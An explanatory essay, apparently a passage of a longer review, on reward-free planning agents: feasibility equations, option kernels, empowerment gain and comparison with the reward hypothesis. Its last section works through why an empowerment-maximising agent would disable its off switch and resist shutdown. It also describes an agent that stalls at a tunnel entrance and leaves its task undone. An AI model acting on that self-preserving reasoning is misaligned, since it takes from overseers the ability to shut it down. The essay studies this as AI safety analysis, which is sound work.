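To solve the equation, a program sets every state's feasibility to zero and recalculates all the values until they stop changing. The hut gets a feasibility of 1 on the first pass, and the starting bank gets 0.9 on the second, by way of the bridge. The value of 1 also spreads back along the path by one cell per pass. It reaches the starting bank on the eleventh pass, and the path then replaces the bridge as the best choice.

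The program has to start with $\kappa = 0$. In a sealed room with no goal and no hazards, the equation reduces to $\kappa = \kappa$, so $\kappa$ keeps its starting value. If that value were 1, the program would predict certain success even though it can't reach the goal.

The planner uses time only to break ties, picking the action with the shortest expected time to success from those with the highest feasibility. It would therefore take the path rather than the bridge even if the path took a million steps and the bridge failed only once in a million crossings. Ringstrom and Schrater acknowledge that their equations encourage overly cautious policies, and they describe a set of options calibrated for different levels of risk as unfinished work. On his website, Ringstrom says he is building agents whose decision theory can be changed after training, so that they are not tied to expected value.

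A designer could also make the reward maximiser take the path by raising the discount factor above about 0.988 or by adding a penalty of more than about 2.7 for falling in. The example therefore shows a difference in default behaviour but does not settle whether the feasibility equation is really a reward equation with unusual settings.

### A table of endings

An agent with several tasks needs more than a single number for feasibility. It also needs to know where it will be when it finishes a task and how long the task will have taken. Ringstrom and Schrater therefore calculate an option kernel, $\eta(s_f,t_f|s)$, for each policy. It gives the probability that the policy, started in state $s$, ends in state $s_f$ after $t_f$ steps, with successes and failures listed separately.

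For the bridge, the option kernel has an entry of 0.9 for success at the hut after one step and an entry of 0.1 for failure in the water after one step. For the path, it has a single entry of 1 for success at the hut after ten steps. The success entries always add up to the feasibility, and all the entries together add up to 1. To keep the total at 1, the planner also ends an attempt when the agent enters a state from which it can no longer reach the goal, such as a pit with no ladder, even if no constraint forbids going there.

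Because an option kernel runs from a starting state to a distribution over final states and times, one kernel can take over where another stops:

$$\eta_{12}(s_2,t|s) = \sum_{s_1}\sum_{t_1} \eta_2(s_2,\,t-t_1|s_1)\;\eta_1(s_1,t_1|s)$$

In the formula, the second policy starts from each place and time at which the first might end. Suppose the agent next wants to walk from the hut to a well, which takes five steps and succeeds with probability 0.8. If it crosses by the bridge, it reaches the well at step 6 with probability 0.72. If it takes the path, it reaches the well at step 15 with probability 0.8. The agent calculates these figures without simulating either journey step by step, and it can reuse the hut-to-well kernel in any other plan that passes through the hut.

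This way of planning goes back to *Jump Operator Planning* (Ringstrom, Hasanbeig and Abate, 2020), which addressed tasks made up of several sub-goals with rules about their order. It summarised each policy by where it starts and ends, so a planner could jump from sub-goal to sub-goal and reuse the same policies across many tasks.

An ordinary value function loses this information because it combines probability and delay in one number. With a discount factor of 0.95, a value of about 0.86 could mean a 90% chance of arriving in one step or certain arrival in three. Ringstrom and Schrater mention an exception when nothing is random and every step has the same cost. Dividing the total cost by the cost per step then gives the exact arrival time.

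They also concede that an engineer could recover most of the information from a reward-trained policy by running it forward through the transition kernel after training and working out when it first reaches each rewarded or penalised state. This takes an extra calculation for every policy, after which the value function is no longer used. The argument for option kernels is therefore partly about convenience. A reward maximiser with a good model could build the same table, but its training objective gives it no reason to.

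### How a walk affects thirst

Animals have to keep track of much more than their position. An agent that walks ten steps also gets thirstier with each step. Ringstrom and Schrater give each such quantity, including hydration, its own small transition kernel. Hydration can go up or down, but the agent can change it only indirectly, by moving and acting in the physical world.

An affordance function gives the probability that an action in a particular place will change some other quantity. For example, drinking at the lake raises hydration, while any action elsewhere lets it fall. Similarly, picking up a key changes an entry in a list of possessions from 0 to 1. Another function describes how these quantities affect the physical world, so that having the key makes a locked door passable.

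This lets the model include limits that accumulated reward does not have. If a character in a video game can carry at most 999 coins, the model's coin count stops at 999. The agent can also spend the coins later, which it cannot do with accumulated reward.

Tracking an agent's position, hydration and possessions together is difficult because the number of combinations multiplies. With 100 positions, 20 levels of hydration and three objects that the agent either has or lacks, there are 16,000 combined states. A full transition table would need 256 million entries for each action, compared with a total of about 10,500 for separate position, hydration and possession tables.

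The planner can keep the tables separate because hydration usually falls at the same rate wherever the agent walks. To predict hydration after a walk, the planner therefore needs only the walk's duration. It reads the duration from the option kernel, runs hydration forward by that many steps and multiplies the probabilities. Ringstrom and Schrater prove that this factorisation holds within a region where the background changes stay the same.

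When the background changes differ between regions, the planner treats each region separately. In one of the paper's examples, an agent heats up in one region and cools down in another. It would overheat if it walked straight to its goal, so it detours into the cold region and returns to the hot one at a point nearer the goal before it freezes.

The river example shows a weakness in this shortcut. Suppose the agent has eight units of water, loses one per step and dies at zero. It would now die on the path before reaching the hut, so the bridge is the better choice by 0.9 to 0. But the method calculates the policy for each goal from position alone, which favors the path. The planner would correctly predict that the path is fatal and discard it, but it would find the bridge only if another option happened to include it. Ringstrom and Schrater's proof treats the policy for position alone as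 optimal for the full problem too, which seems to require the extra assumption that nothing runs out on the way. They note that their proofs were still under peer review.

### Searching through sequences of goals

The planner now has an option for each useful thing the agent can do, such as drinking at a certain lake or picking up a certain key. Ringstrom and Schrater combine the separate tables into a goal kernel, which predicts the agent's whole situation after any of these options: its location, thirst and possessions, and the time. The planner tries out sequences of options in this kernel and keeps the sequence with the highest feasibility.

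The search branches at every step, so the number of possible sequences can grow exponentially. In one example, an agent has to collect passengers from two hotels and drive them to the airport, earning one dollar per round, until it has the ten dollars it needs to get into a club. With three options at each of thirty steps, there are $3^{30}$ sequences, or about 206 trillion. If the agent treats a whole round as one additional option, it needs only ten choices among four options, which gives about a million sequences. It cannot always use such combined options, because some problems need the steps in a different order.

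Another way to cut the search is to solve part of the problem in the abstract. Suppose the agent must pick up a key before it picks up honey. A planner can work out without a map that no sequence starting with the honey will succeed, and drop all such sequences before simulating any movement. Ringstrom and Schrater call this sublimation. They prove that a task's feasibility in the real world is never higher than in the abstract version, so the planner discards nothing that could have worked. The abstract solution also remains valid if the key and the honey change location.

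These savings do not remove the exponential growth. If nothing is random, the search is certain to include the best plan as long as each combination of position and action has its own option, which takes the agent to that position and then performs that action. With 100 positions and five actions, that makes 500 options and 125 million sequences of three options. A much smaller set is enough when the other quantities, such as possessions, change only through the agent's own actions. But thirst increases by itself, and Ringstrom and Schrater leave the best choice of options for such cases to future research.

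### The honey badger

Their main demonstration combines all of this. A simulated honey badger on a grid has to bring honey and flowers to a friend on the far side of a mountain range. The door to the mountain pass is locked, and a sleeping bear guards the key. The badger has to fetch the key first, because the smell of honey or flowers would wake the bear. It must also avoid a fire and drink at a lake before it dies of thirst. Each move goes in the intended direction 95% of the time.

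The best plan the search found succeeds with probability 0.3 and violates a constraint with probability 0.7. The plan is poor, but the example was meant to demonstrate the calculation. The planner computes both probabilities before the badger moves, and it can break the 0.7 down by stage and hazard. A safety engineer could use such figures to reject a plan in advance, whereas a single expected return for the same plan would be much harder to interpret.

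The badger commits to the order of its errands before it sets out. Each option reacts to events, so a badger that slips sideways will correct its course. But if an errand takes longer than expected, the badger cannot decide to go back to the lake in response. Ringstrom and Schrater say they have not yet provided a method for finding plans that react this way when outcomes are random. A badger that could revise its plan might well do better than 0.3.

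The badger sets out on such a dangerous trip because staying at home has no chance of delivering the honey. Staying therefore has a feasibility of zero, and any plan with some chance of success beats it. The same equation that makes an agent walk a million steps to avoid a tiny risk will make it accept a 99% chance of death if there is no safer way to reach the goal, because death and harmless failure both count as zero. Any protection against goals that aren't worth the risk has to come from how the agent chooses its goals.

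### Choosing goals by empowerment gain

A list of possible goals comes directly from the affordance function. Every place where an action changes something besides the agent's position becomes a goal, so each lake and each fruit tree gets its own option. To choose between them, the agent uses empowerment, with options taking the place of single actions:

$$\mathcal{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(o^n)} I(O^n;\, S_n, T_n \mid s)$$

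Here $o^n$ is a sequence of $n$ options, $S_n$ is the agent's full situation when the last option ends, and $T_n$ is the time when it ends. Time is part of the outcome because options take different numbers of steps. Reaching the same place at noon and at dusk therefore counts as two outcomes.

Options extend the horizon with little added computation, as in the hierarchical empowerment of Levy and colleagues. If an agent has six options that each take about ten steps, a sequence of three covers about thirty steps, and there are only 216 such sequences. Choosing among five single actions at each of thirty steps would give about $10^{21}$ sequences.

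The agent then looks for the sequence of options $\mu$ with the greatest empowerment gain, which Ringstrom calls valence:

$$\mu^* = \arg\max_\mu\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{E}_n(s_\mu) - \mathcal{E}_n(s)\big]$$

where $s_\mu$ is the situation in which the plan leaves the agent. The second term is the same for every plan, so it does not affect which plan comes out best. It tells the agent whether even the best plan is an improvement on staying where it is.

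Consider a key. Without it, an agent can reliably bring about four distinct outcomes, which gives 2 bits. With it, the agent can open a door and bring about eight, which gives 3 bits. The key is therefore worth 1 bit:

$$\log_2 8 - \log_2 4 = 1$$

A duplicate of the key adds nothing. Because the scale is logarithmic, the key adds less for an agent that already has many choices. The same four possibilities behind the door add only 0.06 bits if the agent already has 100 possible outcomes. The key's value also depends on the agent's condition. If the agent is too thirsty to reach the door alive, the key adds nothing until the agent drinks.

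Ringstrom and Schrater calculated the value of a key at every position in a small grid, with a horizon of three. When they used single actions, the key raised empowerment only near the door, because an agent farther away could not reach the door in time, but when they used options, the key had value all over the grid.

Without the key, the agent in this grid could perform only one task, so its option empowerment was zero. It could still walk freely, but it scored the same as a dead agent. A short horizon can therefore fail to distinguish a living agent from a dead one. Suppose a thirsty agent can only go to the lake, but after drinking it could bring about any of eight outcomes. With a horizon of one option, its empowerment is zero bits. With a horizon of two, its empowerment is 3 bits and would fall to zero if it died.

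Ringstrom argues that an agent choosing plans by empowerment gain will seek freedom and avoid internal states that would end its control over its body and surroundings, which is why it is called the Self-Preserving Agent. It will do so in advance, for instance by drinking before a long walk. Nobody has to write a penalty for dying, which makes the behaviour attractive in a robot that must look after itself. It also raises the question of whether the robot would let anyone switch it off.

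Empowerment gain also lets the agent judge whether a risk is worth taking, which feasibility does not. Suppose the badger has 2 bits of empowerment at home and would have 3 after a successful trip. If the trip has a 70% chance of killing it, and death leaves it with 0 bits, its expected empowerment afterwards is $0.3 \times 3 = 0.9$ bits, a loss of 1.1. The badger will therefore stay at home if it has that choice. The trip would be worthwhile only if success left it with more than 6.7 bits, equivalent to about 100 distinct outcomes.

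The badger would have little reason to visit its friend if its designers hadn't given it that task. Handing over honey and flowers would add to its empowerment only if doing so let the badger do something new. Ringstrom and Schrater demonstrate the two halves of their theory separately, with a badger that plans towards a goal it was given and a grid in which they calculate what a key is worth. Neither demonstration shows an agent repeatedly choosing its own goals and facing the consequences.

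### Received value and derived value

Ringstrom's case against reward goes beyond planning. A reward maximiser receives its values as a stream of numbers and has no way to work out why those numbers matter. For example, a key might be worth 5 because a designer assigned it that value. If the locks change, the key is still worth 5 until somebody edits the reward function.

Ringstrom and Schrater argue that an agent can derive the value of a goal from its world model. This answers an objection they raise themselves, that replacing unexplained rewards with goals and constraints seems only to move the problem, since somebody has to write those too. Planning produces the goal kernel, which makes it practical to calculate empowerment over long periods, and the agent uses empowerment to rank its goals. For example, a key has no value to an agent whose world model doesn't include the door it opens,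 but it becomes worth 1 bit once the door is added, without any new training. They even define an agent as a system that can work out what something means for its own functioning and treat that as a reason to act.

Opponents of the reward-free approach hold the reward hypothesis, the claim that every goal or purpose can be understood as maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives. David Silver and colleagues defended a stronger version in 2021, arguing that all the abilities of general intelligence could arise from maximising reward. Ringstrom and Schrater accept that reward maximisation could in principle lead an agent to develop something like their option kernels, but they doubt that today's deep learning systems will find such kernels, and they deny that reward explains why anything is valuable. Ringstrom's workshop paper *Why Open-Ended Agency Should be Formalized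 on Hierarchical Empowerment-Gain Maximization* also argues that reward is insufficient for agents that keep acquiring new goals throughout their lives, because the control problems are too complex.

The argument about planning is the more convincing of the two. A table of when and where plans end is more useful for combining plans than a single discounted total, and the proofs and small examples support this. There is less evidence that the method is better in practice. Ringstrom and Schrater do not test it against a reward-trained agent, because they argue that reward-based Bellman equations cannot solve their problems efficiently. Deep reinforcement learning can handle complicated games, but without the guarantees or readable predictions they want.

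The agent derives the key's value from the model, but the designer still influences that value by deciding what the model distinguishes. If the designer divided each of the four places behind the door into two, the same key would raise the number of outcomes from 4 to 12 and be worth 1.58 bits instead of 1. The list of options matters just as much, which is why the agent with only one task had zero bits of empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues' box experiment showed that the choice of sensors matters too.

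In all of these examples, the map is also small, made by hand and correct. Ringstrom and Schrater assume that the agent already has the transition kernels and the affordance function, and their method needs a list of discrete states. They suggest that engineers could train neural networks to factorise their internal representations in the same way, but they have not tried it.

An agent that learned its model would face model exploitation again. Suppose the agent would fall into the river on one bridge crossing in ten, but its model gave the bridge no chance of failure. Both routes would then have a feasibility of 1 in the model, and the tie-break would favour the bridge because it is shorter.

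## Is empowerment just another kind of reward?

Ringstrom's agent scores each plan and picks the one with the highest score. A sceptic could say that this is all anyone means by maximising reward, and that the labels "feasibility" and "empowerment" change nothing. If the sceptic is right, what researchers have learned about reward maximisers also applies to these agents.

### What the reward hypothesis claims

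The sceptic relies on Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which treats every goal as maximising an expected total of reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) combines it with John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Together, the two imply that solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI. Silver and colleagues' "reward is enough" thesis makes a similar claim about the abilities that intelligence involves.

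*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) examines the reward hypothesis for Markov rewards, which depend only on the agent's latest step. It considers tasks defined by a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories, and finds that each kind includes some tasks that no Markov reward can express.

One of its counterexamples has two states. Suppose a robot can take the same two actions in each of two rooms, and its owner accepts any policy that uses a different action in each room. If a reward made both acceptable policies optimal, both actions would be optimal in both rooms. A policy that used the same action in both rooms would then also be optimal, although the owner rejects it.

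Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly what preferences must be like for the hypothesis to hold. They start from preferences over histories, which are records of everything the agent observed and did. Four conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

- The agent can compare any two prospects, even if only to find them equally good.
- Its preferences contain no cycles.
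- If it prefers an apple to a banana, it also prefers a lottery ticket for the apple to an otherwise identical ticket for the banana.
- For any three outcomes, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.

The fifth condition is their own. Adding the same step to the front of two histories may weaken the preference between them, but only by a factor that depends on that step. Preferences meet all five conditions if and only if the value $u$ of a history has the form

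$$u(x \cdot h) = r(x) + \gamma(x)\,u(h)$$

where $x$ is a step, $h$ is the history that follows it, $r$ is a reward and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that may vary from step to step.

These conditions exclude some goals that people seem to have. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a single reward leaves no room for values that cannot be compared, and recommends openness to other ways of describing an agent's goals. Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy as a possible example of such values. But empowerment is measured in bits, so amounts of it can always be compared, and the sceptic can grant this point.

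### The case that nothing has changed

Potential empowerment is a maximum over everything the agent could do, so in a world with fixed dynamics it depends only on the state. For example, if the robot vacuum's sensor reports only the room and the horizon is one step, its empowerment is 0.76 bits in either room when the battery is charged and zero when the battery is flat. An engineer could give a Q-learner a table of these values as its reward. The Q-learner would then look for the same policy as an agent that maximised the discounted sum of its potential empowerment.

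Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019), in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, also observe that adding precomputed empowerment to a task reward gives "an ordinary MDP", because the empowerment term is just another fixed signal that depends on the state. SEE trains its empowerment-seeking policy in much the same way, but with estimates instead of exact values.

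Choosing plans by empowerment gain still amounts to maximising a reward, with the gain as a single reward at the end of the plan. An agent that adds up its empowerment at each step differs only in its reward function, but it can choose different plans. Suppose an agent starts with 1 bit of empowerment. One plan gives it 3 bits for ten steps and then leaves it with 1. Another gives it 1 bit for ten steps and then leaves it with 3. The undiscounted totals are 31 and 13, so an agent that adds up its empowerment takes the first plan. The gains are 0 and 2, so Ringstrom's agent takes the second.

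The feasibility equation also has the form that Bowling and colleagues derived, with reward $f_g f_c$ and discount factor $(1-f_g)f_c$. Here the discount factor is literally the probability that the attempt continues, which matches Murphy's interpretation of discount factors. In the river example, a designer could give a reward of 1 at the hut, end the episode at the hut or in the water, and apply no further discounting. The expected return would then equal the feasibility, which is 0.9 for the bridge and 1 for the path.

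Ringstrom and Schrater's planner compares feasibility first and uses time only to break ties, a rule that is harder to express as a single reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that, apart from degenerate cases, no single reward can rank all policies by one reward first and by another only to break ties.

The sceptic can still match the planner's choice in any one finite world by setting the discount factor close enough to 1. With a million-step path and a bridge that fails once in a million crossings, the factor would have to differ from 1 by no more than about a trillionth. No single factor works for every world, because a longer path would require one even closer to 1.

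### When the world changes

An agent that sits in an unlocked room for an hour and never tries the door has the same history as an agent that does the same in a locked room. Any total reward calculated from what happened is therefore the same for both. Their empowerment differs because it depends on what they could have done.

Skalse and Abate call tasks of this sort modal, a term from philosophy for facts about what is possible or necessary. Their example is the instruction "you should always be *able* to return to the start state", which an agent can obey without ever going back. They define a modal reward function as one that takes the transition kernel as an input, along with the state and action. Empowerment fits this definition because a state's empowerment depends on the kernel.

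For any modal reward and any one environment, there is provably an ordinary reward that ranks all policies in the same order. No single ordinary reward does this in every environment, unless the modal reward's dependence on the transition kernel has no effect on the ranking. A sceptic can therefore always replace the modal reward with a table of ordinary rewards, but needs a different table for each environment.

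Empowerment depends on how actions affect the world, and no single ordinary reward can match it in every world. Suppose one did. In a world where no action changes anything, every state has zero empowerment and all policies tie, so the reward must be the same for every action in a given state. Now take a world where the agent's first action puts it in one of two states that it can never leave. Both have zero empowerment, so the reward must be the same in both. Repeating this for every pair of states makes the reward the same everywhere, so it ranks all policies equally. But an empowerment maximiser doesn't rank all policies equally in every world, since it prefers, for example, a room with four exits to a sealed cell.

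The sceptic might respond by enlarging the state to include the rules of the world, so that "four exits open" and "all exits blocked" become different states with different rewards. That works for changes the designer foresees. Skalse and Abate object that writing such a reward is laborious and requires detailed knowledge of the environment. For example, to reward the ability to return to the start, the designer would have to list every state from which the agent can get back. They argue that this defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is meant to work in unknown environments.

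Their objection is weaker for an agent with a world model, because the agent can write the reward table itself and rewrite it when the model changes. At any moment such an agent may well be maximising a reward, but it derives that reward from its current model by a fixed rule, so its behaviour can adapt to a new lock or door without anyone editing the reward.

That adaptability is one practical reason to want modal objectives. Skalse and Abate consider an agent that trains in a simulation and then works in the real world. Telling it to avoid states from which it could quickly reach danger, rather than only the dangerous states themselves, leaves a margin for errors in the simulation.

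### When the score depends on the policy

The equivalence also fails for effective empowerment, the information that the agent's actual behaviour carries about its future state. With a fixed reward for each step, an agent that tosses a coin to choose between two policies has an expected return equal to the average of theirs, so the mixture can never score higher than both. But a mixture can have higher effective empowerment than both. Suppose the agent can step left or right and each move always works. "Always left" and "always right" each carry 0 bits, because the outcome is certain, while tossing a coin to choose between them carries 1 bit.

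Leibfried and colleagues ran into this difficulty in the version of their method that learns empowerment and the task together. The agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\left(\alpha R(s_t,a_t) + \beta \log\frac{p(a_t|s_t,s_{t+1})}{\pi(a_t|s_t)}\right)\right]$$

where $R$ is the task reward and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. The fraction compares the probability of the action once the outcome is known with its probability beforehand. Both probabilities depend on the policy $\pi$, so the score for a step changes whenever the policy does. Standard proofs about reward maximisation no longer apply, and Leibfried and colleagues had to prove separately that the problem has a unique set of optimal values and that their algorithm finds them.

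The difference between empowerment and reward is smaller in practice than in the mathematics. SEE, for example, trains its skill policy with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, although the reward changes as the classifier learns.

### What the agent stores and who sends the signal

The sceptic's argument is about what an agent maximises and leaves open what it remembers. An option kernel $\eta$, which records where and when a policy ends, can produce an ordinary value for any reward $r$ that the agent collects when the policy ends:

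$$v(s) = \sum_{s_f}\sum_{t_f} \eta(s_f,t_f|s)\,\gamma^{t_f}\,r(s_f)$$

The value alone is not enough to recover the kernel.

Reinforcement learning can also separate predictions from rewards, using the successor representation. This stores how often a policy is expected to visit each state, with later visits discounted. Multiplying each state's figure by its reward and adding the results gives the policy's value. Ringstrom and Schrater object that two successor representations cannot be chained to predict the result of following one policy and then another, because they record expected visits, not where a policy ends. However, a reward maximiser could also use option kernels, which do record this.

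Ringstrom and Schrater also emphasise that their agent works everything out from its world model, so its values involve no "received quantities". The reward hypothesis does refer to a "received" signal, but Bowling and colleagues allow either the agent to compute that signal from its own observations or an outside observer to supply it. Their theorem covers both cases. The source of the signal therefore doesn't affect whether the agent counts as a reward maximiser, though it does affect who can change the signal.

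### Reward and utility

People who study AI risk often assume that agents come closer to maximising expected utility as they become more capable, so that expected-utility maximisation is the "limit" of agency. Some people in the AI safety community who read Ringstrom's 2022 paper argued that a capable agent without a reward function shows this assumption is wrong. Others replied that reward and utility are different concepts, so an agent without a reward function can still maximise utility.

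The reply is correct, and the conditions that Bowling and colleagues list show why. The first four guarantee a utility function, which assigns a number to each complete history so that the agent prefers the option with the highest expected number. The fifth is needed to split that number into rewards that each depend on a single step. Without it, we can still define the reward for a step as the change in utility it brings, but calculating that reward may require remembering everything that happened before.

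Defenders of the larger conclusion answered that an agent that always seeks empowerment cannot be maximising a utility, because empowerment summed over a lifetime is not a meaningful quantity of information. But a utility function only has to rank prospects correctly, whether or not it measures a quantity of anything. The standard objective for potential empowerment already adds up bits over time, and a computer can maximise it without difficulty.

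Ringstrom's agent looks much like an expected-utility maximiser. Feasibility is the expected value of a utility that is 1 for success and 0 for everything else, and the agent chooses its goals by expected empowerment gain. The tie-break on time is a small exception, because the planner will not give up any feasibility to save any amount of time. This violates the continuity condition, which requires some gamble between the best and worst outcomes to be as good as the middle one.

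An agent that maximised effective empowerment would be a clearer exception, because it would prefer a coin toss between two policies to either policy alone. But being able to build such an agent does not settle whether capable agents tend towards expected utility. Settling that would require an argument about how training, competition or self-modification changes agents over time, and Ringstrom and Schrater's demonstrations involve none of these.

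It is also too easy to describe an agent as maximising something. Skalse and Abate note that any fixed, deterministic policy is optimal for some reward, such as one that is 1 whenever the agent does what the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. Describing the agent this way adds nothing to what we know from its policy. A reward or utility function is informative only if it is simpler than the behaviour it describes and still predicts what the agent will do in new circumstances. By that standard, "it maximises empowerment" is a better description than a table of rewards for one flat.

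### Free energy and maximum occupancy

The same question applies to other reward-free objectives. *Empowerment, Free Energy Principle and Maximum Occupancy Principle Compared* (Moreno-Bote and Ramirez-Ruiz, 2023) compares three reward-free objectives in environments where the agent can observe the full state.

Researchers have found that empowerment maximisers prefer unstable fixed points. A fixed point is a state in which a system stays if nothing disturbs it, and it is unstable if a slight push sends the system away. An upright pole, which the agent can tip either way, is unstable, while a hanging one is stable. This preference explains why empowerment balances poles and pendulums so well, and suggests that these standard demonstrations are unusually favourable to it.

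The free energy principle, from neuroscience, describes organisms as acting to keep their observations close to what they expect or prefer. Sajid and colleagues' FrozenLake agent used a version of it. Moreno-Bote and Ramirez-Ruiz show that the principle is equivalent to reward maximisation in certain cases. This is unsurprising because, once there is nothing left to learn, expected free energy only scores outcomes by how well they fit the agent's preferences.

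Moreno-Bote and Ramirez-Ruiz propose their own alternative, the maximum occupancy principle, in which the agent spreads its behaviour over as many different paths of actions and states as it can. In tests on a grid and with a pole on a cart, the other two kinds of agent kept to a small set of states and actions. The occupancy maximisers kept moving, in ways the two researchers compare to exploring and dancing.

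This difference in behaviour matters to the sceptic's argument because, in a finite world with an ordinary reward, at least one optimal policy is always deterministic. A reward maximiser therefore never needs to vary what it does in a given state, so an agent that must keep varying its behaviour cannot be maximising such a reward. The behaviour of empowerment maximisers that settle in one spot, like the hiker who stays on the peak, doesn't rule this out. However, both test environments were simple, and variety isn't valuable in itself, since an owner might well prefer a robot that stands still to one that dances.

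### Giving an empowerment maximiser a task

The obvious way to get an empowerment maximiser to do requested work is to add a task reward, as Leibfried and colleagues did. They expected empowerment to help most early in training, when the agent's policy is still poor. On simulated robots, their combined methods initially outperformed standard model-free algorithms and ended up competitive with them. Here, empowerment mainly helps the agent learn, while the task reward still defines success.

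Catenacci Volpi and Polani, in *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, wanted the agent to keep its options open while it carries out a task, in case the goal changes. They count only those mixes of action sequences that do well enough at the task:

$$\max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n;S_n|s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[Q(s,A^n)] \ge \bar{Q}_s$$

Here $Q(s,a^n)$ is the expected return if the agent executes the sequence $a^n$ and then acts optimally, and $\bar{Q}_s$ is the minimum average return the designer will accept in state $s$. The calculation adapts the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm by increasing the probability of sequences with high expected return as well as those with distinctive outcomes. A weight $\mu$ sets how much the return counts.

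They tested this on a 9 × 9 grid where each move went as intended 80% of the time and every step gave a reward of −1 until the agent reached the goal. With $\mu$ at zero, two-step empowerment averaged 1.93 bits over all states. An agent that drew its first two moves from the corresponding distribution over action sequences, then took the best route to the goal, would need about 1.8 more steps on average than an optimal agent. When $\mu$ was very large, the policy became optimal for the task, and empowerment fell close to zero in most states because only a few action sequences were still good enough. With $\mu$ at 0.25, the agent always reached the goal but went through highly empowered states where it could.

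The agent behaved less usefully when the weight $\mu$ was small. In a test with a four-step horizon, the shortest route to the goal led through a narrow tunnel, where the agent had few options. At $\mu = 0.03$, the agent stopped at the entrance. At 0.04, it stopped one cell further in. It went through and reached the goal only when $\mu$ was raised to 0.17. Catenacci Volpi and Polani interpret the stopping as caution, since an agent waiting at the entrance can still respond if the goal moves. Waiting would be sensible if the goal were likely to move, but an owner whose goal is fixed would see a robot failing to do its job.

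They also tried to make the two parts of the objective fully consistent by repeatedly recalculating the task values from the policy that the combined objective produced. The calculation oscillated without converging, so they used the task values of the optimal policy throughout.

Combining the objectives therefore solves the problem of the idle robot, but it brings back the work that the reward-free approach was meant to avoid. Someone has to write a reward function for the task and choose how much weight to give it relative to empowerment. The right weight depends on the environment, as the tunnel shows, so the designer may again end up adjusting it until the behaviour looks right.

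## Why would an empowerment maximiser protect itself, and does a reward maximiser do the same?

An empowerment maximiser would avoid shutdown without being told to, because after shutdown all of its actions have the same result and its empowerment is zero. It has an even stronger reason to keep itself running than to wait at the entrance to a tunnel, which it does to keep its options open. Whether a reward maximiser tries to survive depends on its reward function.

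### Staying alive without a penalty for death

*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) tested this in a small block world similar to Minecraft. The agent can move in four directions, take or place a block on any of its six sides, destroy the block it is carrying, or do nothing. To estimate a state's empowerment, it simulates 1,000 random sequences of 15 actions from that state in an exact copy of the world and takes the logarithm of the number of different locations where they end. It always chooses the action that leads to the state with the highest estimate.

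In one experiment, a stream of lava separated the agent from most of its world. An agent next to lava dies, which in this simulation means only that its move actions stop working. The agent usually picked up a block of earth, placed it over the middle of the stream and walked across. It compared only states one action ahead, so it did not plan the bridge. Each step towards building it, such as picking up the block, happened to increase the number of places the agent could reach within 15 steps.

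In another experiment, lava spread from one corner every fifth turn and could have covered the whole surface. Salge and colleagues watched about 50 trials, and no agent died. Most agents put down a block and stood on it as an island, sometimes with no room to move. Others dug a hole, closed it above them and excavated tunnels, or stopped the lava with a dam and a trench. Every trial started under the same conditions, so the agents' strategies differed only because the sequences to simulate were chosen at random.

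These agents knew exactly how the lava would behave, which makes survival much easier than if they had to learn it. Salge and colleagues accept that an ordinary reinforcement learner with a large penalty for touching lava would probably avoid it too. They did not train one, but they argue that it would only avoid the lava, whereas their agent also dug caves and built bridges for mobility.

Ji and colleagues compared an empowerment-seeking agent with a reward maximiser in Crafter, a Minecraft-like game. Their SEE agent, which learns skills and then seeks out places where it can use many of them, learned to dodge and kill zombies and skeletons. Early in training it also built houses out of plants and crafting tables when enemies appeared at night. An agent given a reward of 1 for every step it stayed alive learned survival skills but not the more complex crafting. The evidence is mostly qualitative,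 but it suggests that an empowerment maximiser treats survival as a condition for doing other things.

The SEE agent survived even though Ji and colleagues measured its empowerment over its inventory alone, not its health. A dead agent cannot change its inventory, so staying alive still mattered. A designer therefore can't remove the drive to survive just by hiding the agent's condition from the measure, because an agent that has to be running to control what the sensor registers has a reason to keep running.

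### An off switch in numbers

Suppose an agent has 2 bits of empowerment at every step and discounts the future by a factor of 0.9. After this step, there is a single 50% chance that its operators will shut it down permanently. It can disable the switch at no cost, in which case it keeps its 2 bits for ever, worth $2/(1-0.9) = 20$ bits in total. If it leaves the switch alone, it gets 2 bits now and has an even chance of the rest:

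$$2 + 0.9 \times 0.5 \times 20 = 11$$

The agent therefore disables the switch. Reward maximisers in the same position make different choices:

| What the agent maximises | Leaves the switch alone | Disables the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment of 2 bits per step | 11 | 20 |
| Reward of 1 per step | 5.5 | 10 |
| Reward of 1 for a task it finishes next step | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| Reward of 1 for a task it finishes this step | 1 | 1 |
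| Reward of −1 per step | −5.5 | −10 |
| Reward of 1 for shutting down next step | 0.45 | 0 |

An agent that gets a reward of 1 per step behaves just like the empowerment maximiser. An agent with a task to finish protects itself until the task is done, and is indifferent after that. The last two agents prefer to leave the switch alone, and would press it themselves if they could.

Unlike a reward maximiser, an empowerment maximiser can never prefer permanent shutdown to staying on, because shutdown gives it zero empowerment and mutual information is never negative. It is indifferent only when staying on would also give it no control over anything. A designer could subtract 3 bits from the score at every step, which would make shutdown better than a future at 2 bits per step. But the agent might look for a state worth more than 3 bits, and once there it would again try to prevent shutdown.

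The empowerment maximiser would also permanently give up almost half of its 2 bits per step to stay on, because disabling the switch is worthwhile if it leaves the agent with more than 1.1 bits per step. More generally, if the chance of shutdown is $q$, disabling the switch gains the agent $18q$ bits, so a 1% chance is enough to justify giving up to 0.18 bits.

The 2 bits for the present step don't yet account for the possible shutdown. If the horizon extends past the shutdown, the switch reduces the agent's empowerment before anyone uses it. Half the time, every action would lead to the same dead state, so the agent has 1 bit at this step instead of 2, and the total for leaving the switch alone falls to 10.

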